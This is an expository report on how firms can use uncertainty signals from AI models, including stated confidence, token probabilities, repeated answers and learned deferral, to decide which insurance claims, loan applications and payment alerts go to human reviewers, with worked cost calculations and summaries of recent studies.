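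When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability it assigns to the decision word can be very different from the chance that the decision is correct. After three sentences explaining why the policy covers burst pipes, for example, the next word is almost certain to be "pay", even if the first sentence misstates the policy. The probabilities of the earlier words are also hard to use, because a low one may only reflect a choice between two synonyms.

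### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token probabilities come at no extra cost where the model's provider supplies them, but many providers don't. A firm can instead prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which adds only a few words to the output. The model generates this percentage as text, like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express certainty, which doesn't give it information about how often people who sound certain are correct.

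Stated confidence is much more reliable in some models than in others. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98%, but the model was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on one version of the test and mildly overconfident on the other. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A firm therefore has to retest the signal whenever it changes models.

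*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as questions became harder, and hard cases are the ones a trigger should select. A trigger could still work if a model overstated its confidence by the same amount on every case, because it only needs to rank cases. Models that answered without reasoning first gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports, so many cases tie and a threshold on stated confidence can move only in large steps. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for models that reasoned first and 0.48 for those that did not.

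A bank might prefer small models because it can run them on its own computers, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. It also found that the entropy of their token probabilities is better at separating wrong answers from right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that further training can reduce overconfidence, but the bank would need access to the model's weights or a provider willing to do the training.

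### Repeated answers and checks on the document

A firm can also ask the model the same question five times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers agree. This costs about five times as much as asking once. It catches errors on questions where the model switches between two answers, but it misses errors the model repeats every time, such as reading a smudged 8 as a 3, because all five answers agree.

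Two studies compared these signals on extracting fields, such as amounts and account numbers, from business documents. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) used 267 fields from real invoices, and GPT-4o got about a quarter of the fields wrong. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on three sets of invoices and advertising order forms for the Singapore bank OCBC. The table gives each signal's AUC for ranking correct fields above wrong ones.

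| Signal | Extra cost | AUC, Kumar | AUC, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | None, if available | 0.705 | – |
| Stated confidence | A few words | 0.692 | 0.550–0.736 |
| Agreement among five answers | Four more answers | 0.744 | 0.544–0.728 |
| Combined score | Text recognition, more readings and a trained classifier | 0.928 | 0.908–0.996 |

Kumar's sample contained only about 71 wrong fields, too few to rank the first three signals reliably. The advantage of the combined scores is much larger than the differences among those three signals, and it appears in both studies. Each combined score comes from a small classifier trained on fields already known to be right or wrong.

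Kumar had the language model read each invoice twice, once to find a particular field and once to list whatever the document contained. The classifier compared the two answers and also used the sharpness of the image and the confidence of separate text-recognition software. The text-recognition features alone reached an AUC of 0.896, which Kumar attributes to many errors coming from documents that are hard to read. Token probabilities were also more useful than their average alone suggests, since a classifier trained on a fuller set of statistics about them, such as the lowest probability in the answer, reached 0.880.

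Jin and colleagues checked whether each value was legible, appeared where that field usually appears on similar documents, obeyed rules such as net plus tax equals gross, and matched a second model's answer. A classifier combined these checks into a score, and position on the page contributed most to it. With a limit of 10% errors among automatically accepted fields, the bank could have accepted between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields using the model's own confidence signals, and between 49% and 72% using the combined score. A bank would want far fewer errors than 10% in account numbers, and it would need past documents with verified answers to train the classifier.

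### When the answers disagree

When five answers split three to two, the two dissenting answers might rest on a misreading, or they might mention a policy exclusion that the other three missed. The vote count is the same in both cases. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether the content of a disagreement helps predict if the majority is right. Five copies of one language model, each instructed to reason in a different style, answered 2,750 questions. When they disagreed, the same model read the answers and rated features such as how much evidence the two sides shared and how strong the minority's arguments were. A logistic regression then used the ratings and the vote to estimate the probability that the majority was right.

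The average AUC rose from 0.770 for vote counting to 0.802. The content of the disagreement helped most when the votes were split. On one set of questions, the AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.814 in cases where no more than three of the five answers agreed. However, across all four sets, asking one model to read all five answers and give its own answer and confidence did slightly better on such cases than Jiang's method, with an average AUC of 0.736 compared with 0.711. The gain therefore seems to come from reading the arguments rather than from Jiang's way of scoring them.

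When all five answers agree, vote counting gives every case the same confidence, so its AUC is 0.5. Jiang reports an AUC of 0.59 for the new method on unanimous answers in one set of questions. This is hard to explain, because the method appears to give all unanimous cases the same ratings. Even if the result is correct, 0.59 is too low for a review trigger to rely on.

The method needs five answers per question and another reading whenever they differ. They differed on 59% of the questions, which would have been the review rate for an insurer that sent every split vote to a person. Mixing two different models in the team reduced splits and made vote counting more accurate on the two question sets where Jiang tried it. All the questions came from general tests of knowledge and reasoning, not finance, so an insurer would have to repeat the comparison on its own claims.

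### Disagreement between a fraud model and an agent

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested a similar idea on simulated mobile payments. An ordinary classifier scored each payment, and those with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 were eligible for investigation by a language-model agent. The agent could look up the payment's details, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts involved, and similar past payments. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", which would send the case to a person.

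On 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, the agent was right 39 times. A rule that treated every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud was right 43 times. The agent disagreed with the classifier on eight payments and was wrong on six of them, each time with a coherent written explanation. It never escalated a payment, so the option to escalate did not work as a trigger for human review.

Sharma then tried sending a payment to a person if the agent and classifier disagreed and the classifier's score was either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. This selected two payments, both of which the agent had got wrong. The other 58 were decided automatically, and 39 of those decisions were correct. But Sharma devised the rule after looking at the same 60 payments, so the result doesn't show how the rule would perform on new ones.

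Sending all eight disagreements between the agent and the classifier to a person would have caught six of the agent's errors. Among the other 52 payments, the two agreed on the wrong answer 15 times. They weren't independent, because the agent saw the classifier's score before deciding. A bank that wants to use disagreement as a signal could hide the score until the agent has answered. It would also need a test with a realistic share of fraudulent payments, which made up about 0.13% of the full dataset.

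### Checks against policy rules

A language model may make an error by guessing at a missing fact. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, created 635 synthetic applications for small-business insurance and a 143-page guide to which businesses the insurer would accept. In 127 applications, a decisive fact was missing and no outside source supplied it. For example, the insurer might cover a grocery only if it was smaller than 5,000 square feet, but nothing in the file gave its size. The right response in all 127 cases was to refer the application to an underwriter.

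GPT-5.2 handled 56.7% of these 127 cases correctly when it had to decide in a single step. The share fell to 53.5% when it was also given the most relevant passages of the guide. A third system had separate steps for identifying missing facts, searching outside data for them and referring the application if the search failed. It handled 84.3% correctly but still got about 20 cases wrong. It took an average of 4.7 seconds per application, compared with 1.6 seconds for the single step, but the extra time is small compared with the time an underwriter spends.

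This kind of completeness check can trigger review without any measure of confidence, but it can't catch a fact that is present and misunderstood. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, had a model extract facts from synthetic injury claims, cite evidence for each and attach a confidence score. Their system also checks that the figures are consistent, so that the cost so far cannot exceed the predicted final cost. They warn that facts can pass such checks and still be wrong. For instance, if the model attributes treatment for an old back injury to the current claim, the cited text is genuine and the totals add up.

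### Why confidence in each step is not enough

*InsClaimBench* (2026) breaks insurance policies and laws into rules that are either true or false for a given claim, such as whether the customer disclosed a relevant fact truthfully. It tests six language models on 3,780 generated files for motor, property and health claims, with an average of about 23 rules each. The table shows the results for the two models whose payout decisions were most accurate.

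| Measure | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on whether to pay | 80.19% | 80.05% |
| Correct decision and amount | 64.26% | 69.72% |
| Individual rules judged correctly | 89.31% | 95.48% |
| Claims with every rule judged correctly | 14.68% | 36.90% |

Human claims experts who reviewed a sample made the correct payout decision 96.79% of the time.

Accuracy is lower for whole claims than for single rules mostly because a model must judge all 23 rules correctly to get a claim right. A model that judges each rule correctly 95.48% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 23 right in about 35% of claims, close to the 36.90% observed. The same calculation gives about 7% for Kimi-K2.6. Its actual figure is twice that, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in certain claims.

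A confidence threshold for each step is misleading when a decision depends on many steps. Suppose an insurer automates a claim whenever the model is at least 95% confident in its answer on every rule, and that confidence is perfectly calibrated. With 23 rules and independent errors, the chance that all the answers are right could be as low as 31%. For 95% confidence in the whole set, the model would need about 99.8% confidence in each answer.

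Many wrong rule judgments don't affect the payout decision. GPT-5.6 Sol got at least one rule wrong in 63% of claims but still made the right payout decision in about three-quarters of those. It also made the wrong payout decision in 14% of the claims where it got every rule right, possibly because it made the rule judgments and the payout decision in response to separate requests. If an insurer could identify and review every claim with a wrong rule judgment, it would review 63% of claims and still miss a quarter of the wrong payout decisions.

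An insurer should therefore test its trigger on whole claims, including the amount paid. It could also calculate the payout implied by the model's rule judgments, compare it with the payout the model gives directly, and send the claim to a person if the two differ. The researchers did not test this or any other uncertainty signal. Their claim files were synthetic, and they note that real files may have missing or conflicting evidence.

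### Predicting mistakes in photographs

Models that analyse photographs often give probabilities, though these can be high even when the model is wrong. Küchler, Kröll and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation*, studied a model that divides photographs of cars into body parts for the claims company ControlExpert. It gives every pixel a probability for each of 70 types of part. To estimate the cost of repair, an insurer needs to know which part is damaged, but the model can label a reflection on a door as a strip of trim.

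The researchers trained a second model to predict which segments, or connected areas with one label, were reliable. A segment counted as reliable if its label was correct for more than half of its pixels. The second model's inputs were the segment's size and label and several averages of pixel uncertainty, such as the entropy of the probabilities. Trained on about 3,000 labelled photographs, it reached an AUC of 0.915 on about 1,000 others. Without the size and label, the AUC was 0.890.

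Removing the segments that the second model rated unreliable reduced the average number of wrongly identified types of part per photograph from 6.3 to 1.4. The average number of correctly identified types also fell, from 11.2 to 10.6. Küchler and colleagues suggest that an insurer could automate a claim if all the damage is on reliable segments. But they tested only the identification of body parts, not the detection of damage, the estimated cost or the work of a reviewer. An insurer would still need to find out how often a wrongly identified part leads to a wrong payment.

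A second model can also predict errors in a language model's text when a firm has no access to the first model's internal probabilities. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a language model assigned 100% confidence to numerous answers that the second model gave less than a 1% chance of being right, and all of those answers were wrong. But people still had to review 79% of the responses to raise overall accuracy to 95%. A signal can be very good at finding the most obvious errors and still leave too many others for a firm to automate much.

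### Testing the trigger and the reviewer together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluated the whole arrangement of model, trigger and reviewer. Their method, READY, looks for the lowest-cost rule that meets a target for overall accuracy. If *c* is the automation rate, *a* is the model's accuracy on the cases it decides and *h* is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, then

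overall accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The researchers tried this on 750 audits of patient records, using 16 AI systems. The trigger flagged an audit for human review if the system's stated confidence was below a limit. They chose the limit on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of a confidence interval for overall accuracy was at least 76%. No people reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no limit could have achieved more than 90% overall accuracy.

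Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet 5 passed with a review rate of 29.6% and GPT-5.4 with 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. By the formula above, it was about 84% accurate on the cases it decided automatically, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's rule would still have passed if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's required 81%.

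Other systems failed in ways that an accuracy score alone would not have shown. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and no threshold met the target short of sending every case to review. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but it did not pass because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%.

The review rate at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and had a better confidence signal, but it needed almost twice as many reviews because the nearest limit it could use overshot the target by 11 percentage points. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

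An insurer could apply READY to closed claims, but it would need a much higher target than 76%. It should also measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases the trigger selects, since these are likely to be harder than average.

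## Turning a signal into a review rule

An uncertainty signal ranks cases, but a lender still has to decide how many its underwriters should review. The standard rule, which goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, is that a person should review a case when review has a lower expected cost than the best automatic decision.

In the simplest version, every mistake costs 1 and a review costs *c*. If the chance of default is *p*, the better automatic decision is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, so a review lowers the expected cost when *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. With *c* = 0.2, cases at 0.88 and 0.96 get the same automatic decision because both are above 0.8. A lender therefore needs accurate probabilities of default (PDs) mainly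 near *c* and 1 − *c*.

### The band for a perfect reviewer and a fallible one

A lender's mistakes don't all cost the same. Suppose that turning away a good borrower (a false alarm) costs 1, approving someone who defaults costs 10, and a review costs 0.5. If one unit is £300, a missed default costs £3,000 and a review £150. For an applicant with a PD of *p*, the expected costs of the two automatic decisions are

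approve: 10*p*

decline: 1 − *p*

These are equal at *p* = 1/11, or about 0.091, which is the lender's cutoff.

A reviewer who is always right costs only 0.5 per case. Review is cheaper than approval when 10*p* > 0.5, which means *p* is above 0.05. It is cheaper than declining when 1 − *p* > 0.5, which means *p* is below 0.50. A perfect reviewer should therefore see every applicant with a PD between 0.05 and 0.50.

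Now suppose the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, both for applicants who would repay and for those who would default. The expected cost of a review rises to

0.5 + 0.1 × [10*p* + (1 − *p*)] = 0.6 + 0.9*p*

Comparing this with each automatic decision gives the new limits:

cheaper than approving: 10*p* > 0.6 + 0.9*p*, so *p* > 0.6/9.1 ≈ 0.066

cheaper than declining: 1 − *p* > 0.6 + 0.9*p*, so *p* < 0.4/1.9 ≈ 0.21

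The table shows the costs for six applicants.

| PD | Approve | Decline | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong 10% of the time | Cheapest with the fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Approve |
| 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Approve |
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.68 | Review |
| 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.74 | Review |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.87 | Decline |
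| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.14 | Decline |

The reviewer's mistakes lower the top of the band much more than they raise the bottom. An applicant with a PD of 0.30 is fairly likely to default, and approving her by mistake costs 10, so the lender does better to decline her without a review. The band also depends on which kind of mistake the reviewer makes. If the reviewer never approved a defaulter but wrongly declined 10% of good borrowers, the band would run from about 0.059 to 0.44.

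The review band disappears if reviewers make too many errors. Review is most valuable at the cutoff, where either automatic decision costs 0.91. A reviewer with an error rate of *e* costs 0.5 + 1.82*e* there, which is more than 0.91 once *e* exceeds 22.5%. At these costs, a lender whose underwriters are wrong more often than that should automate every decision. Before setting the band, a lender needs to measure how accurate its reviewers are on the cases they would get. The July 2026 conformal benchmark by Singh and colleagues includes the same cost formula for a fallible reviewer.

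### What the reviewer can find out

A fixed error rate is a reasonable assumption for a payment, where the bank can phone the customer. It is less reasonable for a loan, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. A more general rule compares the cost of a review with the value of what the reviewer might learn:

value of review = cost of the best decision now − average cost of the best decision after the review

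For example, a lender might have two applicants. The first has a PD of 30%, based on past borrowers. The second's PD is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, which averages 16%. Without a review, the lender declines both, at expected costs of 0.70 and 0.84. The table gives the value of three kinds of review.

| What the reviewer learns | PD known to be 30% | PD either 2% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the file and the score | 0 | 0 |
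| Which PD is right | 0 | 0.39 |
| Whether the applicant will default | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The 0.39 comes from the 50% chance that the second applicant's PD is really 2%. In that case, the lender would save 0.78 by approving her at a cost of 0.20 instead of declining her at a cost of 0.98.

The usual form of Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer knows the outcome, as in the last row, so it responds to total uncertainty, both aleatoric and epistemic. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a rule that corresponds to the middle row, in which the model abstains when its expected regret is above a set limit. Regret is the extra loss from using the trained model instead of the best possible model with the same inputs.

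Chow's rule compares total uncertainty, *T*, with the cost of abstaining, while theirs compares only the epistemic part, *E*. They prove that their rule minimises expected regret plus the cost of abstaining. They also show that *E* generalises two familiar measures, equalling the variance of the ensemble members' predictions under squared-error loss and mutual information under cross-entropy loss. With a lender's own costs, *E* is the gain from learning which probability of default is right.

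Franc and Paplham tested the rule only on simulated data, fitting a curve to noisy points. In 3,000 trials at each training set size, their rule had the lowest regret across automation rates. With little data, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. With more data, that rule abstained mainly where the outcome was noisy. The test favoured their rule, because it measured regret, which their rule minimises, and because the model was given the right form of the curve. A lender has to estimate *E* from an ensemble, and if every member makes the same mistake, the estimate will be close to zero.

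For lending, their reasoning is right about the applicant whose PD is known to be 30%. An underwriter with the same file can't improve on a well-supported estimate, so a review would waste £150. At these prices, their reasoning also rules out reviewing the second applicant, because 0.39 is less than 0.5. Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer would send both to an underwriter. A lender that uses the review band calculated for a perfect reviewer may therefore pay for many reviews that cost more than they save.

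But the epistemic rule assumes the model's inputs are fixed, while an underwriter can ask for more information. Suppose six months of bank statements would split applicants with a PD of 30% into two equal groups, with PDs of 2% and 58%. The lender would approve the first group and decline the second, and the review would again be worth 0.39. The epistemic signal for these applicants is zero, so the rule would never select them. A lender can use past files to estimate the value of requesting a document by comparing how well it could predict default with and without it.

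*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to Franc and Paplham. It splits an AI model's risk into four parts and sends cases to a person when the aleatoric part is too large. It then uses the person's answers to reduce the epistemic part and correct systematic bias. This makes sense in that setting because the model has to predict a human judgment and the paper assumes the reviewer always gives the correct one. In tests on language, images, driving and robotics, the system needed 25–81% fewer human answers than the alternatives.

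The type of uncertainty that should trigger a review therefore depends on what the reviewer can learn. For a suspicious payment, total uncertainty is a good guide because a phone call may show whether the payment is legitimate. Total uncertainty is also a good guide for a claim that depends on how to read a policy, if an experienced adjuster can work out the answer. For a loan, the lender should count epistemic uncertainty plus any apparent randomness that an underwriter can remove by asking for documents.

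### When reviewers are the bottleneck

The cost rule sets the edges of a band, but the number of cases inside it depends on how the scores are distributed. Muric and Minton estimated that in one simulated population, reviewing 20% of cases would give an F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.93. On their own record-matching system, where most scores were very close to 0 or 1, reviewing fewer than 3% was enough for 0.985. They had no verified answers for that system, so the 0.985 figure depends on its scores being calibrated.

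If the band contains more cases than staff can review, each review takes up the underwriter's time and also delays or displaces another review. *Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for this in the review threshold by adding the cost of the waiting that each extra minute of checking causes for other cases. Because the threshold and the queue length affect each other, more than one combination of the two can be self-consistent.

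*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best rule for a review queue of limited size. A case goes to a person when the expected cost of accepting the model's answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the expected cost of lengthening the queue. The threshold for review rises as the backlog grows.

Their formula for waiting costs shows how quickly this happens. If reviewers finish one case every five minutes and each case costs *h* for every five minutes it waits, clearing a queue of *b* cases costs *h* × *b*(*b* + 1)/2, provided no more arrive. With *h* = 0.002 and 99 cases waiting, adding one more raises the total by 0.2. A review then effectively costs 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the perfect reviewer's band shrinks from 0.05–0.50 to 0.07–0.30, dropping the cases farthest from the cutoff.

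In the same study, the system learns whether the model was right only when a person reviews the case. If the model happens to be right in the first few reviews at some confidence level, a simple average may make such cases look safe. The system then stops sending them to reviewers and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which stays low until reviewers have completed enough cases.

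The method was tested on mathematical and medical questions, with the assumption that the experts were always right. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could clear every case before the next one arrived. The method suits payment alerts better than loans, because an underwriter's decision doesn't reveal whether the borrower would have defaulted.

### Fixed limits, quotas and ranked queues

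Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications on an ordinary day. The signal exceeds the limit for 100 of them, and underwriters have time for 120 reviews. One day, 2,000 applications arrive with the same mix of cases.

| Rule | Ordinary day | Day with 2,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, first come, first served | 100 reviews | 200 flagged, 120 reviewed, 80 carried over |
| Quota of 120, chosen at the end of the day | Top 12% of cases reviewed | Top 6% reviewed, none carried over |
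| Fixed limit with a ranked queue | 100 reviews | Top 120 of the 200 flagged cases reviewed, the other 80 wait |

The fixed limit treats identical files the same way whatever day they arrive, but it creates a backlog. With room for only 20 extra reviews a day, underwriters need four ordinary days to clear the 80 cases, and new applicants wait behind them.

A quota keeps the workload steady, but an applicant's chance of a review depends on who else applied that day. On the busy day, the lender automatically decides 120 applications that it would have reviewed if it had kept to its usual top 12%. On a quiet day with 500 applications, it reviews 24% of them, including many with little at stake. A quota can also hide a problem with the model, because the number of reviews would stay at 120 even if the extra applications came from a new type of borrower that the model handled badly. A lender with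 a quota should therefore track the signal value at which each day's reviews stopped.

A lender that promises instant decisions can't wait until evening to choose the highest-ranked cases. If it fills the review quota in order of arrival, the quota runs out about 60% of the way through the busy day, and later applicants get no review however doubtful their cases. Setting the quota as a share of applications avoids this but doesn't limit the work, since 12% of 2,000 applications is 240 reviews.

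A ranked queue makes the best use of each hour if it orders cases by expected saving per minute of review, highest first. A case that would save £60 in ten minutes should come before one that would save £120 in half an hour. But new cases can keep overtaking those near the bottom, so the lender also needs a maximum waiting time.

Quotas are popular partly because they seem to avoid arguments about costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has, and that firms often don't know what their errors cost. It proposes instead to limit the share of cases on which a model abstains. But a quota still sets an implicit price on each review. A lender that stops at 120 reviews when the next one would save £200 is acting as if a review cost more than £200. It may have good reason to, but it should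 compare that figure with the cost of hiring another underwriter.

For most lenders, the sensible choice is a ranked queue with two limits. A minimum expected saving prevents pointless reviews on quiet days, and a maximum wait ensures that applicants still get an answer on busy days. Any later change to these limits needs formal approval, like a change to the model.

### Cases that nobody reaches in time

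A lender that sets a maximum wait must decide in advance what happens to cases that reach it. Under the cost rule, each case should get the cheaper automatic decision. With the costs above, that means approving an applicant with a PD of 0.06 and declining one with a PD of 0.15. Other rules may not allow this. For example, if the law allows only a person to deny a claim, an insurer can only pay it or keep the customer waiting.

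Payments have the tightest deadlines. In Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates about 36 million Pix payments a month among 1.08 million accounts, using statistics from Brazil's central bank. In the simulation, a held payment goes through if no analyst reaches it in time. It is then irreversible, and criminals typically move the money on within minutes.

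The table compares several rules. A fixed rule blocks payments with the highest fraud scores and sends the next highest to analysts. A queue-aware rule never blocks a payment automatically, and it raises the score needed for an alert as the queue grows. Results are shares of the money that victims sent to fraudsters. The rest of the money was recovered afterwards or stopped when the criminals tried to pass it on.

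| Analysts | Rule | Alerts that expired | Stopped at the victim's payment | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, with more at busy hours | Fixed | 2% | 56.5% | 12.1% |
| Six, with more at busy hours | Queue-aware | 1% | 51.6% | 22.1% |
| Six, spread evenly over the day | Fixed | 52% | 35.6% | 27.1% |
| Six, spread evenly over the day | Queue-aware | 3% | 44.7% | 26.7% |
| Three, with more at busy hours | Fixed | 77% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
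| Three, with more at busy hours | Queue-aware | 12% | 40.2% | 31.4% |

With no intervention, victims lost 78.5% of the money. With enough analysts, the fixed rule did best, because blocking the clearest frauds automatically left analysts free to review the doubtful payments. With half as many analysts, most of the fixed rule's alerts expired and its advantage disappeared. The queue-aware rule appeared to do best with four analysts in an early set of runs, but ten new runs didn't confirm this.

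The last column overstates how well the fixed rule would work if only one bank adopted it. With three analysts, the rule made up for many missed payments by stopping the money later, as it moved between criminals' accounts. This worked because every bank in the simulation used the same rule. The share stopped at the victim's payment is a better guide for a single bank, and by that measure the queue-aware rule did much better when staff were short.

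Changing the analysts' shifts helped more than changing the rule. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours around when payments arrive reduced the fixed rule's expired alerts from 52% to 2%.

The simulation also compared two versions of the queue-aware rule. One became stricter by raising its score limit, and the other by flagging a smaller share of each hour's payments. With three analysts, the share version lost 39.9% of the money and the score version lost 31.4%. The share version did better only when the researchers made the fraud model much worse. Many payments then had scores at or near the maximum, so the score limit could not rise high enough to exclude them, and 99% of alerts expired. A bank should check that its score limit has room to rise before relying on it in a busy hour.

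All these results depend on assumptions about the analysts. Zeimarani and colleagues found no public data on review times or accuracy, so they assumed that a typical review takes six minutes, that analysts stop 55% of payments that criminals trick customers into making and 85% of those from hijacked accounts, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of genuine payments. A bank with slower analysts would run out of capacity sooner. The percentages in the results are therefore less useful than the general pattern, which a bank could test by putting its own review times into the simulator.

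### Learning to defer

The rules so far use one error rate for every reviewer and every case. Learning to defer estimates how likely the model and a particular reviewer each are to be right on a case, then sends the case to whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about one alert and an analyst has a 60% chance, while for another alert the figures are 80% and 95%. An ordinary trigger would send the analyst the first alert because the model is less sure of it, but learning to defer would send the second because the analyst is more likely than the model to get it right.

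To do this, a bank needs past human decisions in cases where it later learned the truth. Few banks publish such data, so researchers have mostly simulated it. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulates 50 fraud analysts judging applications for bank accounts. The applications come from a synthetic dataset modelled on real ones, which contains one million applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. Some analysts rely heavily on the model's score, some consider only a few characteristics, and some are more likely to reject older customers by mistake.

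The researchers tested three rules for assigning cases in 300 scenarios, which varied how many cases each analyst could take and how many analysts were absent. The simplest rule declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. The other two rules predicted each analyst's mistakes and assigned cases accordingly. A missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.05.

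In tests with a mixed team of analysts, the model alone had a total cost of 918. The simple rule reduced this to between 746 and 768, depending on the scenario, while the two rules that accounted for each analyst's abilities reduced it only to between 765 and 790. The researchers suggest that there were too few past decisions on real frauds to predict analysts' mistakes well. When all the analysts were of one type, the better of these two rules beat the simple one for three of the four types, probably because the analysts' behaviour was easier to predict.

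A second study, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), had better results using a method called DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF trains one model on the whole team's past decisions, so it needs only one analyst's decision per case. A solver then divides each batch of alerts among the analysts and the fraud model to maximize the expected number of correct decisions, weighted by cost, without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

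In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 with the fraud model alone, 4.00 with random assignment, 3.63 with another learning-to-defer method and 3.40 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF outperformed the other learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4%, which is close to the average gap between these two methods.

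This test examined who should review each alert. The share of alerts sent to people was fixed, because the fraud model and the nine analysts each had to take about a tenth of them. In the two scenarios where false alarms were penalized least, predictions of which analysts would be right were no better than chance, so any gain there probably came from choosing the right alerts for the model.

In both studies, the simulated analysts' mistakes follow a formula based on the features of the case, which may be easier for a model to learn than the habits of real people. The FiFAR paper says that simulated analysts can't replace real ones and that a working system would need to learn from real decisions. The results therefore show that assignment can help if analysts' strengths are predictable, but they don't show that real analysts' strengths are predictable.

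Some versions of learning to defer train the fraud model and the assignment rule together, so the model specialises in the cases it will keep. If half the team is ill, a specialised model has to decide alerts that it would normally have passed on, which are the ones it would handle worst. DeCCaF trains the model and the rule separately. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns who is good at what while the system is running, within long-run limits on each person's workload.

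Assigning cases by skill also distorts performance figures, because the best analyst gets the hardest alerts and may appear to make more mistakes than weaker ones. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which makes comparisons fair and provides better data for retraining.

### Combining signals

A lender might use several signals, such as closeness to the cutoff, split votes in an ensemble, distance from past borrowers and missing information. If each signal flags 5% of applications and any one can trigger a review, the review rate could range from 5%, if they all flag the same applications, to 20%, if they never overlap. If the signals were independent, it would be 18.5%. Requiring all four signals to trigger a review would flag almost nobody, and it would miss applicants whose files are unusual but whose scores are far from the cutoff.

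A lender can limit the number of reviews by checking whether a signal could change the decision. Suppose past cases show that PDs for very unusual files can be too low by a factor of five. An unusual applicant with an estimated PD of 1% might have a true PD of 5%, which is still below the cutoff of 9.1%, so the lender can approve her automatically. If her estimated PD were 4%, the true figure could be 20%, and a review might be worthwhile.

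With enough closed cases, the lender can instead feed all the signals into a second model that predicts mistakes, as banks can do for fields read from invoices. Multiplying the predicted chance of a mistake by its cost gives each case an expected cost, so the lender can rank all cases in one queue. Because of selective labels, though, the second model would learn mostly about bad approvals and little about good borrowers whom the lender declined.

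Whichever method it uses, the lender should look at the cases that only one signal flagged. If reviewers changed 9 of 40 decisions flagged only by split votes but 1 of 40 flagged only by distance from past borrowers, the lender could raise the limit for the distance signal and use most of the freed reviews for split votes. It shouldn't drop the distance signal on so little evidence, because unfamiliar cases are rare and a serious mistake among them may not have appeared yet. Reserving a few reviews each day for cases flagged by distance would let the lender keep collecting evidence.

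A person should review a case regardless of its uncertainty score if the claim file lacks a fact that decides the outcome or a law requires a person to make the decision. If an insurer has time for 120 reviews a day and 40 are compulsory for these reasons, it should set its thresholds for the other cases to fill the remaining 80 places.

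## What reviewers add and which customers are sent to them

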